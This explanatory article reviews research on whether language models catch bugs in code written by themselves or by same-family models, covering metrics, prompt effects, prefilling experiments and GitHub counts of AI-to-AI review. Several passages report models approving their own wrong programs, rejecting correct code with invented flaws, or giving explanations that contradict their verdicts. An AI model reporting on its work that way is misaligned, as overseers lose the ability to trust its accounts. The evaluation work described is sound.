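# Whether language models detect errors in code written by themselves or by models of the same family

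## What it means for a model to check its own code

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from requests in ordinary language and can also review code. In a review, the model receives a piece of code, usually with the request behind it, and either judges whether the code is correct or lists the defects it finds. Developers use models for both jobs because models write code faster than people can read it. The reviewer of a piece of code is then often the model that wrote it or another from the same family. Such a reviewer is inexpensive and always available, but it may miss the kinds of mistakes that the model that wrote the code tends to make.

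The model that wrote the code is the *generator* and the model that judges it is the *reviewer*; some papers call them the solver and the verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, distinguish three kinds of review. In *self-review*, the generator and reviewer are the same model. In *same-family review*, they are different models from the same family, as when a large Llama 3 model checks the work of a small one. In *cross-family review*, they come from different families, usually from different developers, as when Google's Gemini reviews code by Anthropic's Claude. The boundaries of a family are partly a matter of convention. Lu and colleagues treat a base model (one not yet trained to act as an assistant) and its post-trained version as two families, so they count a base Llama 3 judging a post-trained Llama 3 as cross-family review, though most people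 would put both models in the same family.

A model can review its code in the conversation that produced it, where its earlier reasoning is still visible, or in a new conversation without that reasoning, which is called a *fresh-context review*. The model is the same in both cases, but its context differs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) distinguishes independence of context from independence of model. Song also cautions that a new reviewer model differs from the old one in ability as well as ancestry, so it may find more bugs simply because it is a better reviewer. This caution applies to nearly every comparison in this field.

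### Reading the code and running it

A reviewer that only reads has the code, perhaps the requirement, and what it can infer from them. If it can also run the program on inputs, it gets *execution feedback*, such as results, error messages, and crashes. Researchers nearly always use this feedback to establish ground truth, even when they withhold it from the reviewer. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), for instance, defines correct code as code that meets the problem's specification, and uses test runs to verify this.

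Running code does not by itself settle whether the code is right, and a small constructed example shows why. Suppose the request is for a function that returns the items that appear only once in a list, in their original order, and the model writes this:

```python
def single_items(items):
    """Return the items that appear only once, in their original order."""
    result = []
    for item in items:
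        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

Given the list 4, 7, 7, 9, the function should return 4, 9, but it returns 4, 7, 9. It keeps one copy of every item, which would be correct if the request had been to list each item only once. A reviewer who reads the request that way sees that the loop visits the items in order, skips any it has already stored, and returns the rest. This matches the requirement as the reviewer understands it, so the reviewer approves the code.

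A slip of the pen would have been different. Had the model typed `items` for `item` in the line that stores the result, the code would contradict even the mistaken reading, and a careful reviewer could notice the clash. A misread requirement leaves no such clash to notice. Nor does execution help much if the reviewer has to supply the *test oracle*, the part of a test that states the correct result, from the same reading: it would expect 4, 7, 9, and the test would pass. (*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) examines just this danger for tests that a model writes after the code.)

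In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT then used, for a JavaScript function to find the element that appears only once in a sorted array. The model wrote an ordinary binary search, which locates a value but does not check how often that value occurs. When asked whether the code correctly implemented the description, the model answered yes.

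Models newer than GPT-3.5 still make mistakes about intent. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 148 hard programming tasks and examined about 200 bugs from each. A reader who knew no Python could recognise most of the bugs (169 of 203 for Claude, 156 of 191 for DeepSeek) from a plain-language account of what the code did. Between 43.6% and 46.7% of these recognisable bugs arose because the request left something unspecified and the model made a plausible assumption. For example, it might drop records that the user wanted to keep, or return a fallback value without warning where the user expected an error. Filling a gap in the request is not strictly the same as misreading it, and no reviewer could tell from the request alone what the user wanted. But the effect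 on review is similar, because a reviewer inclined to make the same assumption has no reason to question it.

What the reviewer can see therefore matters. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that a reviewer without a specification can check code only against itself, not against what it was intended to do. That seems a little too strong, because function names, comments and general knowledge of the industry all give some indication of intent. But it does hold for rules that none of these reveal.

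### Measuring a reviewer's errors

The results of Yu and colleagues' experiment also help illustrate the usual measures. GPT-3.5 wrote a Python solution to each of 164 problems, the researchers tested every solution, and the model then judged whether each was correct. The counts were as follows.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 116 | 0 | 116 |
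| Program is wrong | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 158 | 6 | 164 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong programs that the reviewer marks as correct, here 42 of 48, or 88%. *Recall* is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. If each wrong program counts as one defect, recall is 6 of 48, or 12%, and the two rates sum to 100%.

A reviewer can reject a program for a bad reason, or raise a complaint unrelated to the bug, so neither a rejection nor a comment shows that it identified the defect. In one of Zietsman's small trials, Claude reviewed a function that interpolated interest rates by the wrong method. In all five runs it commented on whether the input was sorted, never mentioned the method, and said the function was correct. Counting comments as findings would give that reviewer five, although its recall was zero.

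*Precision* has two senses, which give very different numbers for the same review. In defect finding, precision is the share of reported defects that are real. GPT-3.5 rejected six programs and all six were wrong, so its precision was 100%. In verification, precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which here is 116 of 158, or 73%. The verification figure needs a baseline, because a reviewer that accepted every program would have reached 71% (116 of 164), the generator's own accuracy. Lu and colleagues call the difference between verification precision and the generator's accuracy the *verifier gain*, which was 2.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5. It is the improvement to expect if the generator keeps trying until the reviewer accepts a program.

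Papers also disagree about which outcome to call "positive". Lu and colleagues call an acceptance a positive, so a wrong program that the reviewer accepts is a false positive. Yu and colleagues call a bug report a positive, so the same program is a false negative. The "false positive rate" in the table above is therefore 88% under one convention and 0% under the other. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, avoid this ambiguity by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

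A reviewer could bring its false acceptance rate to zero by rejecting everything, so a fall in that rate is good news only if false rejections of correct code have not risen in exchange. Jin and Chen gave five models a correct and a buggy version of each of more than 700 small programs, and found that the models often rejected the correct version. They did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a proposed fix.

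### Three questions that need different evidence

The claim that a model "can't check its own work" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

To measure how often a reviewer misses errors, researchers give it a set of wrong programs and count how many it accepts. The 88% above is the result for one model, one prompt and one benchmark. It doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was especially lenient towards its own code, because the comparison included no code by another author, and GPT-3.5 may be poor at reviewing code in general.

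Testing whether a model misses its own errors more often than other models' errors of equal difficulty requires having it review wrong programs from several generators. Difficulty has to be matched because a model's own wrong programs cluster on problems it cannot solve, while another model's will include some on problems the reviewer finds easy, where it can see at once that the answer is wrong. A raw gap between the two rates may therefore show only that the reviewer does not understand certain problems and would have approved anyone's wrong answers to them. The reason for the gap might not matter to somebody deciding whether to merge the code, but it affects the remedy. If the model favours code that looks like its own, hiding the authorship might help. If it does not know the relevant rule, a fresh conversation with the same model will not help, and the review needs a specification or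 a different reviewer that knows the rule.

Whether a second reviewer catches what the first one missed depends on how much their failures overlap. Two mediocre reviewers can cover for each other well if they fail on different bugs, but good reviewers who miss the same bugs add little to each other.

The arithmetic is short. Let $m_A$ be the share of defects that reviewer A misses and $m_B$ the share that B misses. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss a given defect with probability $m_A m_B$. If they are correlated, the covariance comes on top. Each miss is a yes-or-no event with standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two the joint miss rate is

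$$m_A m_B + \rho\,\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their misses are independent, 16% of defects get past both. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the share is $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 28%, and at $\rho = 1$ it is 40%. Out of 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 40, and the second catches 24 of those if the misses are independent, 12 at $\rho = 0.5$, and none at $\rho = 1$.

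Zietsman writes that the joint miss rate of two correlated reviewers approaches that of either one alone. That is right as a description of the far end of the scale. At $\rho = 0.5$, which is a strong correlation, the second reviewer still removes almost a third of what the first let through. So it is not enough to show that two models' errors are correlated; the size of the correlation decides whether a second review is worth its cost. (When the two miss rates differ, $\rho$ cannot reach 1 at all. A reviewer that misses 20% of defects can share at most that 20% with anybody.)

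The formula also illustrates Song's caution about ability. If reviewer A still misses 40% of the defects, adding a second reviewer that also misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 28% undetected. A weaker second reviewer that misses 60% but fails independently leaves 24%, and a stronger one that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves about 18%. Swapping in another company's model changes both $m_B$ and $\rho$, so an experiment that reports only how many bugs both reviewers missed cannot separate their effects. Even a measured correlation may not come from shared training, since some defects are hard for every reviewer.

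Another trial by Zietsman shows that results can depend heavily on which models are paired. In a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel, he swapped the required times for jet and piston aircraft, then had four products review the code five times each without a specification. Claude missed the swap in every run and asserted that the swapped values were the official rule. OpenAI's Codex also missed it every time, while Gemini caught it every time. Someone who had started with Claude would therefore have found the bug by adding Gemini as a cross-family reviewer, but not by adding Codex. All four products missed the bug in every run on a second function, which broke a rule about coding medical diagnoses. These trials are tiny and the bugs were chosen to be obscure, and Zietsman calls the results directional.

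### How common the practice is

On GitHub, the largest host of public code, a developer proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which others review before it is merged. Coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands with little supervision, now open pull requests too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents in public GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026, using traces that these products leave, such as a signature line in the text or an account that belongs to the vendor. At least one AI product had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the code was among the reviewers in 208,145 cases, and a different product was in 45,269, including 4,773 that had both.

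Almost all of these reviews are recent. In the first quarter of 2025, the researchers found 40 pull requests with a same-product review and 57 with a cross-product review. By the third quarter, there were 57,080 and 25,492, respectively.

The counts are lower bounds because they miss agents that leave no signature. The 8.8% is less certain because it depends on how well the method recognises both authors and reviewers. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not tell whether a person had also reviewed the code, and their data exclude private repositories. Checks that an agent makes before it opens a pull request are probably missed too, and GitHub now lists "self-review" among the built-in features of its Copilot coding agent.

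Same-product review predominates largely because of Copilot, which accounts for 166,442 of the 208,145 cases. When an AI product reviewed Copilot's pull requests, that product was Copilot itself 95.7% of the time. The same-product share was 54.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

These figures classify reviews by product, so they cannot be read as rates of self-review in the sense defined above. As Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note, one product may run several models, and different products may share one. In September 2025, inside the period of the count, Copilot's coding agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Sonnet 4, according to GitHub's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in public preview for Copilot coding agent* (2025). Copilot's code review uses what GitHub's documentation describes as a tuned "mix of models", which users cannot change. "Copilot reviews Copilot"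 may therefore be self-review, same-family review or cross-family review, and the public record does not show which. A review by a different product can also be same-family review. The version of Amazon Q in Zietsman's trials was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its review of a pull request by Claude Code would count as cross-product even though both models came from the same family.

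## Asking a model whether the program it wrote is correct

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models improved their answers by criticising and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined some of those results and found that the experiments had used an answer key to select only wrong answers for revision. Because correct answers were never revised, revision could raise a score but not lower it.

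With the answer key, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both improved on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Those gains disappeared when the models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again with no outside information. Huang and colleagues call this procedure *intrinsic self-correction*. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on the same problems, from 75.9% to 74.7%, but on the everyday-knowledge questions a single review halved it, from 75.8% to 38.1%.

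The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions, so its drop on the mathematics problems amounts to 13 answers. The size of the drop also varied with the wording of the review prompt. After one round, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points with one prompt and half a point with another, but no prompt that Huang and colleagues tried raised a score. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

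*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research published up to May 2024. It divided self-correction into writing an answer, producing feedback on it, and revising it. Revision worked when the feedback was reliable, but models given only a prompt could not reliably find their own mistakes. The common assumption among researchers that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it held only for tasks with unusually easy checks, such as a list of names that a model can verify one at a time. For other tasks, self-correction needed either large-scale training for that purpose or outside feedback, for instance from a tool.

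Running a program can reveal its errors, and Kamoi and colleagues name code generation as a task that suits tool-based correction. A model that only rereads its program gets no benefit from this and is in much the same position as GPT-4 rereading its arithmetic.

### ChatGPT as programmer and tester

The 164 Python problems on which GPT-3.5 accepted 42 of its 48 wrong solutions come from HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, and were a small part of Yu and colleagues' experiments. The researchers gave the model three tasks. It wrote short functions for the HumanEval problems in five programming languages and for another 848 to 974 problems in each of 13 languages. It completed 52 unfinished programs in which careless code would create a security hole. It also repaired small buggy programs in Python and Java. The researchers used tests to check whether the functions were correct. Three experienced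 developers also read the repairs and checked the output of a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities.

The model then judged each result under three prompts. The *direct question* was whether the code did what the description required. In the *guiding question*, the model was told that the code was wrong and asked whether this was true. For the *test report*, the model had to report on tests of the code and give a conclusion. It made up inputs for these tests and predicted what the code would return, without running anything.

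When asked directly whether its programs were correct, GPT-3.5 caught few of the wrong ones in any language. It did best in Go, where it rejected 25 of 145 wrong programs, and worst on the larger set of Python problems, where it rejected 4 of 215. Across all languages, it caught fewer than 8% of its wrong programs.

Wording made a large difference. On HumanEval's Python problems, Yu and colleagues also tried a reversed guiding question, which asserted that the code was right.

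| Prompt | Wrong programs rejected (of 48) | Correct programs rejected (of 116) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The code is right": true? | 2 | 0 | 72% |
| Direct question | 6 | 0 | 74% |
| "The code is wrong": true? | 20 | 31 | 64% |
| Test report | 3 | 3 | 71% |

The programs and the reviewer were the same in every row, yet the false acceptance rate ran from 58% to 96%.

Much of the guiding question's success came from making the model more likely to reject any program, right or wrong. On the larger Python set, it led GPT-3.5 to reject 38% of the wrong programs and 35% of the correct ones, hardly better than chance. In Ruby the figures were 38% and about 16%, so the verdicts were sometimes informative. The effect was stronger on the security task, where 13 of the 48 completed programs that ran were vulnerable. When the prompt asserted that a program had vulnerabilities, the model agreed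 for 10 of the 13 vulnerable programs and 31 of the 35 safe ones. Nearly all its explanations of the real vulnerabilities were right, but a developer who didn't know which programs were safe would have had to check 41 warnings to find the 10 vulnerable programs.

Some of these verdicts had little to do with the code. For example, one PHP function correctly added up the cubes of the first *n* even numbers. ChatGPT approved it in reply to the direct question, but in reply to the guiding question it agreed that the function was wrong and offered the same code as a correction. In its test report, it correctly calculated 288 for *n* = 3, but wrote down 216 as the expected result and failed the function for returning 288.

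Yu and colleagues call such reversals "self-contradictory hallucinations". The label is too broad, because they apply it whenever a model rejects code that it wrote after being told to write correct code, even if the code was wrong and the rejection was right. A self-review that never rejected the model's own wrong code would be useless. The troubling cases are those like the PHP function, where the code is correct and the verdict depends on the wording of the question. In each HumanEval language, the direct question produced at most 5 of these cases, while the guiding question produced between 6 and 31.

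### How accuracy hides missed errors

Ranking the prompts by accuracy, shown in the last column of the table, almost reverses their order by number of wrong programs caught. The guiding question caught more than three times as many wrong programs as the direct question, but it has the lowest accuracy.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends heavily on the mix of programs under review. If 70 of 100 programs are correct and the model approves all 100, its accuracy is 70% even though it detects no errors. GPT-3.5 came close to this in Yu and colleagues' Go results, where it caught 1 of 145 wrong programs with the test report prompt. Its accuracy with that prompt was 84%, the highest of the three prompts but slightly lower than if it had approved every program.

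The same effect distorts comparisons between languages. With the direct question, GPT-3.5 was 82% accurate when reviewing its Go programs and 34% accurate when reviewing its Ruby programs. Most of that gap arises because 85% of the Go programs were correct, compared with only 28% of the Ruby programs. The model caught 17% of the errors in Go and 9% in Ruby, a real but much smaller difference.

### Wrong programs that look right

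Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, avoided the problem by giving the reviewer equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, so approving everything scores 50%. They also left out wrong programs that fail in obvious ways. They call the remaining wrong programs *counterfeits*, meaning ones that a model would readily write and that pass a weak check.

Gu and colleagues drew many solutions to each problem from three families of openly available code models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) and selected "counterfeits" from the incorrect ones. An incorrect HumanEval solution counted as a counterfeit if it passed at least 10% of an extended set of tests. For LeetCode, a collection of job-interview problems, it had to finish running within the time limit and give a wrong answer. For ODEX, which tests knowledge of Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python of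 fewer than 500 characters. These criteria are loose, and Gu and colleagues say that a person could easily tell that many of the programs are wrong. One problem asks whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The counterfeit solution compares each string with itself, so it returns yes for every list that is not empty.

The models reasoned step by step, then judged whether each program met its description. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time. They tended to approve programs, as GPT-3.5 had under the direct question, so they did much better on the correct programs than on the counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not show this tendency.

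A second task suggests why the weaker models failed. Gu and colleagues removed the problem description, kept the program, and asked for its output on a given input. The models did well when the program's output was correct. When it was wrong, they often predicted the output a correct program would have produced, and in some sets they did this more often than they predicted the actual output. They seem to have inferred what the code was for, perhaps from the function's name, and answered on that basis. GPT-4 made the same mistake, but less often. For example, one function for checking brackets began with a line that returned False if the text contained a closing bracket. Given "()", GPT-4 reasoned that the line did not apply because the closing bracket came after an opening one, although the line contains no such condition.

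This is a different failure from misreading the requirement. Here the model had no requirement to misread, and it misread the program.

In some of its remaining errors of judgement, GPT-4 identified the bug but dismissed it. For example, a function that counted consonants ignored capital letters. GPT-4 pointed this out, suggested that capitals might not matter, and approved the code, even though it fails one of the examples in the problem description.

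In the last task, repair, a model learned that its program had failed some test but not which one. Repair should be compared with writing the program again, since a fresh attempt also has some chance of being right. In nearly every setting, the fresh attempt did better on most problems. Repair did best with the larger DeepSeek-Coder model on HumanEval, where it beat the fresh attempt on 35 of 81 problems. Models do better when they know which test failed, so for code, the feedback that Kamoi and colleagues found missing has to include what is wrong. Knowing only that an answer is wrong rules out an option on a multiple-choice question, but it does little to narrow down the possible programs.

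Gu and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model solves a problem and how well it judges solutions to that problem. Their design limits what this shows, though, because they kept a problem only if a model had produced at least five correct and five counterfeit solutions to it. This excluded problems that the model could not solve at all, where the same model should have the most trouble judging solutions.

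### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen found the opposite fault. In their shortest prompt, they asked the model only whether the code met the requirement. In a middle version they also asked for an explanation, and in the full version they added a request for corrected code whenever the model answered no. The table gives error rates on HumanEval under the shortest and full prompts.

| Reviewer | Buggy programs accepted, short → full prompt | Correct programs rejected, short → full prompt |
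|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0.0% | 26.2% → 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.1% | 57.3% → 84.1% |

Even with the short prompt, all five models rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The full prompt made them reject more buggy programs as well as more correct ones, but it usually added more false rejections than it prevented false acceptances. On MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o's false acceptances fell from 19 to about zero, while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. One exception was Mistral's model on HumanEval, which rejected slightly fewer correct programs and accepted twice as many buggy ones when the prompt required an explanation but not a fix.

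The request for a fix probably works like the guiding question. Both suggest that the code contains an error, and the models then report one. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

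A model's explanation sometimes contradicted its verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for such mismatches, and the pattern differed by model. In GPT-4o's own mismatches, it had nearly always rejected code that its explanation praised. In Gemini's, it had mostly described a fault and approved the program anyway, as GPT-4 had with the consonants. Even when models correctly rejected a program, they often misdiagnosed the bug. On HumanEval, when Sonnet 4.5 rightly rejected a buggy program, it described the symptom correctly 97.5% of the time and the type of bug 65% of the time.

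To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran the code. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, and overturned the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose by a percentage point or two for most models. The method is less useful in practice because it depends on the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who had tests that good could run them without asking a model first.

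Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, because a short description can allow several behaviours and the reference solution implements only one, as Jin and Chen acknowledge. Small differences in the table mean little. In the experiment with the filter, Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs before filtering, ten points more than in the main experiment with the same kind of prompt. GPT-4o's increase from 26% to 73% is too large to explain by such variation between experiments.

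### Newer models, and code by other authors

GPT-3.5's rates are a poor guide to current models. When Yu and colleagues repeated part of their work with GPT-4, the direct question caught 9 of its 36 wrong Python programs on HumanEval (25%) and 17 of its 38 wrong Java programs (45%), compared with 6 of 48 (13%) and 9 of 57 (16%) for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still accepted most of its wrong programs in both languages. It gained more from the guiding question, rejecting 23 of the 36 wrong Python programs and only 19 of 128 correct ones. A rejection by GPT-4 was real evidence of a bug, while a rejection by GPT-3.5 hardly was.

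Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in these experiments, missed few of the bugs in Jin and Chen's HumanEval experiment. It was not reviewing its own programs, so this result does not replace the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it suggests that false rejection may be as much of a concern as false acceptance in newer reviewers. The prompt's influence seems to have changed less, since changing the prompt affected the results for GPT-3.5 in one experiment and GPT-4o in the other.

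The older rates are even harder to apply to reasoning models. In a later addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues mention o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to recognise and fix its mistakes as it works. The failures that Huang and colleagues observed came from prompting alone, and the survey had already found that large-scale training can help. A model trained this way should deliver fewer wrong programs. But the remaining errors will be ones it missed in its own checking, and it may well miss them again when asked whether the program is correct. The number of undetected bugs could therefore fall substantially while the false acceptance rate stayed high.

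None of this yet shows that a model is worse at judging its own code than code written by others. On HumanEval problems, GPT-4 accepted 27 of its own 36 wrong Python solutions, whereas GPT-4o accepted only 4 of 164 programs with planted bugs. But the two experiments differed in model, prompt and kind of bug, and neither had one reviewer judge comparable programs by several authors, so they show only weak detection in general.

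Gu and colleagues did make this comparison, having several models judge one another's programs as well as their own. They suspected that a model might find its own counterfeits especially convincing, since it had assigned them enough probability to generate them. They found no evidence that models were worse at judging their own programs, or at predicting the output of those programs, than they were with other models' programs. Counterfeits from stronger models also didn't fool reviewers noticeably more than those from weaker models. However, all the programs came from CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, so the study didn't test GPT-4, the only reviewer that judged the programs well, on its own code.

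## The same error presented as the model's own and as someone else's

Gu and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on other models' programs, but the programs differed in more than authorship. For example, one model's bugs may be harder to spot than another's. Another kind of experiment keeps the text fixed and changes only its place in the conversation, so that it appears either as the model's own or as someone else's.

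A chat model reads the whole conversation as one text, in which markers show where each message begins and whether it came from the user or from the *assistant*, the model's own role. The model keeps no other record of what it wrote, so a researcher can place any words under the assistant's marker, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own. Researchers call this *prefilling*. It allows them to present the same error as the model's own or as the user's. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own, it evidently had the knowledge to correct it.

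### Planted errors in reasoning problems

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used this design on three sets of problems. The easiest set has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. The middle set has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 planted an error in a solution to each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the error led to a wrong answer. The hardest set has 448 mathematics problems with solutions in which a language model made an error without being told to. None of the problems involves code, so the results apply to code review only by analogy.

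Each wrong solution appeared in two positions. An *external error* was in the user's message along with the question, and the model wrote a reply. An *internal error* was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, and the user's message contained only the question. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. The model ended its turn without adding anything when the 3 was in its own reply, but answered 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

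The *blind spot* compares how often the model reaches the right answer from each position:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot is 0% if the position makes no difference and 100% if the model recovers only from external errors. Across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy in each position, and their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after an internal error.

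| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

On the school problems, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The gap on the trivial questions is smaller but more surprising, because the models could nearly always answer these questions yet left half of the errors uncorrected. Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately and found an average blind spot of 41.4%. It recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message and from 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply.

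The models were not asked to check anything, so these figures are not miss rates for a reviewer. With an internal error, the model was in the middle of a reply, whereas with an external error it was starting a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design therefore cannot separate the effect of authorship from the effect of a new turn. A developer who asks for a review usually starts a new turn, so some of the blind spot may disappear even if the code stays in the model's earlier message.

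*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same wrong claims in different parts of AI agents' records, which include messages, tool results and stored memories. On school mathematics, models rarely corrected a claim explicitly when it appeared among their own recorded thoughts, but often did when it came from a user, a tool or a memory. The effect therefore does not require the claim to come from a person.

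A model scores on Tsui's benchmark only if it reaches the right answer, so it gains nothing by merely objecting. But the benchmark contains only wrong solutions, so it cannot measure how often a model would abandon a correct one because it came from the user or because "Wait" followed it. Huang and colleagues found that prompts to reconsider led models to abandon correct solutions.

Tests with planted errors also overstate how much it would help to move a model's real errors into a user's message. Tsui collected errors that three small models (Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but the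 true share may be lower, since a model that tries a problem again will sometimes succeed by luck. The figure for planted errors was much higher, at 64.5%, because they can fall anywhere, including on questions that the model finds easy, while a model's natural errors fall mostly where its knowledge is weak and moving them helps little.

### Training data and the word "Wait"

Adding "Wait" to the model's reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on the school problems to about 61% and 60%. Tsui chose these words because several reasoning models often begin with one of them when continuing from a planted error.

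The training data may explain this. After training a model on a large body of general text, developers train it further on example conversations, and the people who write these tend to supply polished answers without false starts. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hold on", in several public collections of training examples. In the ordinary collections, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of output from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which must account for some of the difference, but a model trained only on the ordinary collections would still get few examples of an assistant correcting itself.

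Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) gave more direct evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. A small part of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting external errors, which also shrinks the blind spot because it is a ratio. On the school problems, accuracy with external errors fell from 65% to 56%, but accuracy with internal errors rose from 2% to 36%, so most of the improvement was real. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a habit of rechecking its work that carried over to mathematics.

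Reasoning models had small blind spots in Tsui's tests, and some did better with internal errors than with external ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. With the mode off, the model recovered from 12% of the planted errors. Adding "Wait" with the mode still off raised this to 87%, and switching the mode on raised it to 84%. The model's trained weights were the same in all three cases, so it evidently was able to correct these errors, and the text around the error determined whether it did.

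Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. He recorded their internal activity at the end of each planted error, averaged the difference between internal errors and errors in the user's message, and subtracted that difference while the model processed an internal error. On the school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The model had scored 65.2% with the error in the user's message, so the subtraction closed over a third of the gap. "Wait" barely moved the models' activity in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

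### A mathematical account and its problems

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a general theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model goes on writing. If it grows, the later text comes to agree with the error, and nothing is left to signal that something went wrong. After $T$ steps, the disturbance equals the original one times a product of $T$ matrices:

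$$F = J_T \cdots J_2\,J_1$$

The matrix $J_1$ describes how a small change in the starting state alters the state one step later, $J_2$ does the same for the second step, and so on. The *spectral radius* of $F$, written $\rho$, is the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, repeated multiplication by the matrix makes a disturbance grow if $\rho$ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its relative effect on the state, $\kappa$, exceeds

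$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The theory does not establish that errors reinforce themselves as a model writes, though this is plausible. It assumes that the state at each step equals the previous state plus an update. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, sums of this kind link successive layers at a single position in the text, while attention passes information from one position to the next. The product of matrices therefore does not describe how an error in one word affects the words that follow.

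The theory also treats an internal error as a disturbance in the state and an external error as ordinary input. In Tsui's experiments both were ordinary input, because the researcher had planted them. The theory attributes the blind spot to the act of generating an error, so it cannot explain a blind spot for errors that the model did not generate.

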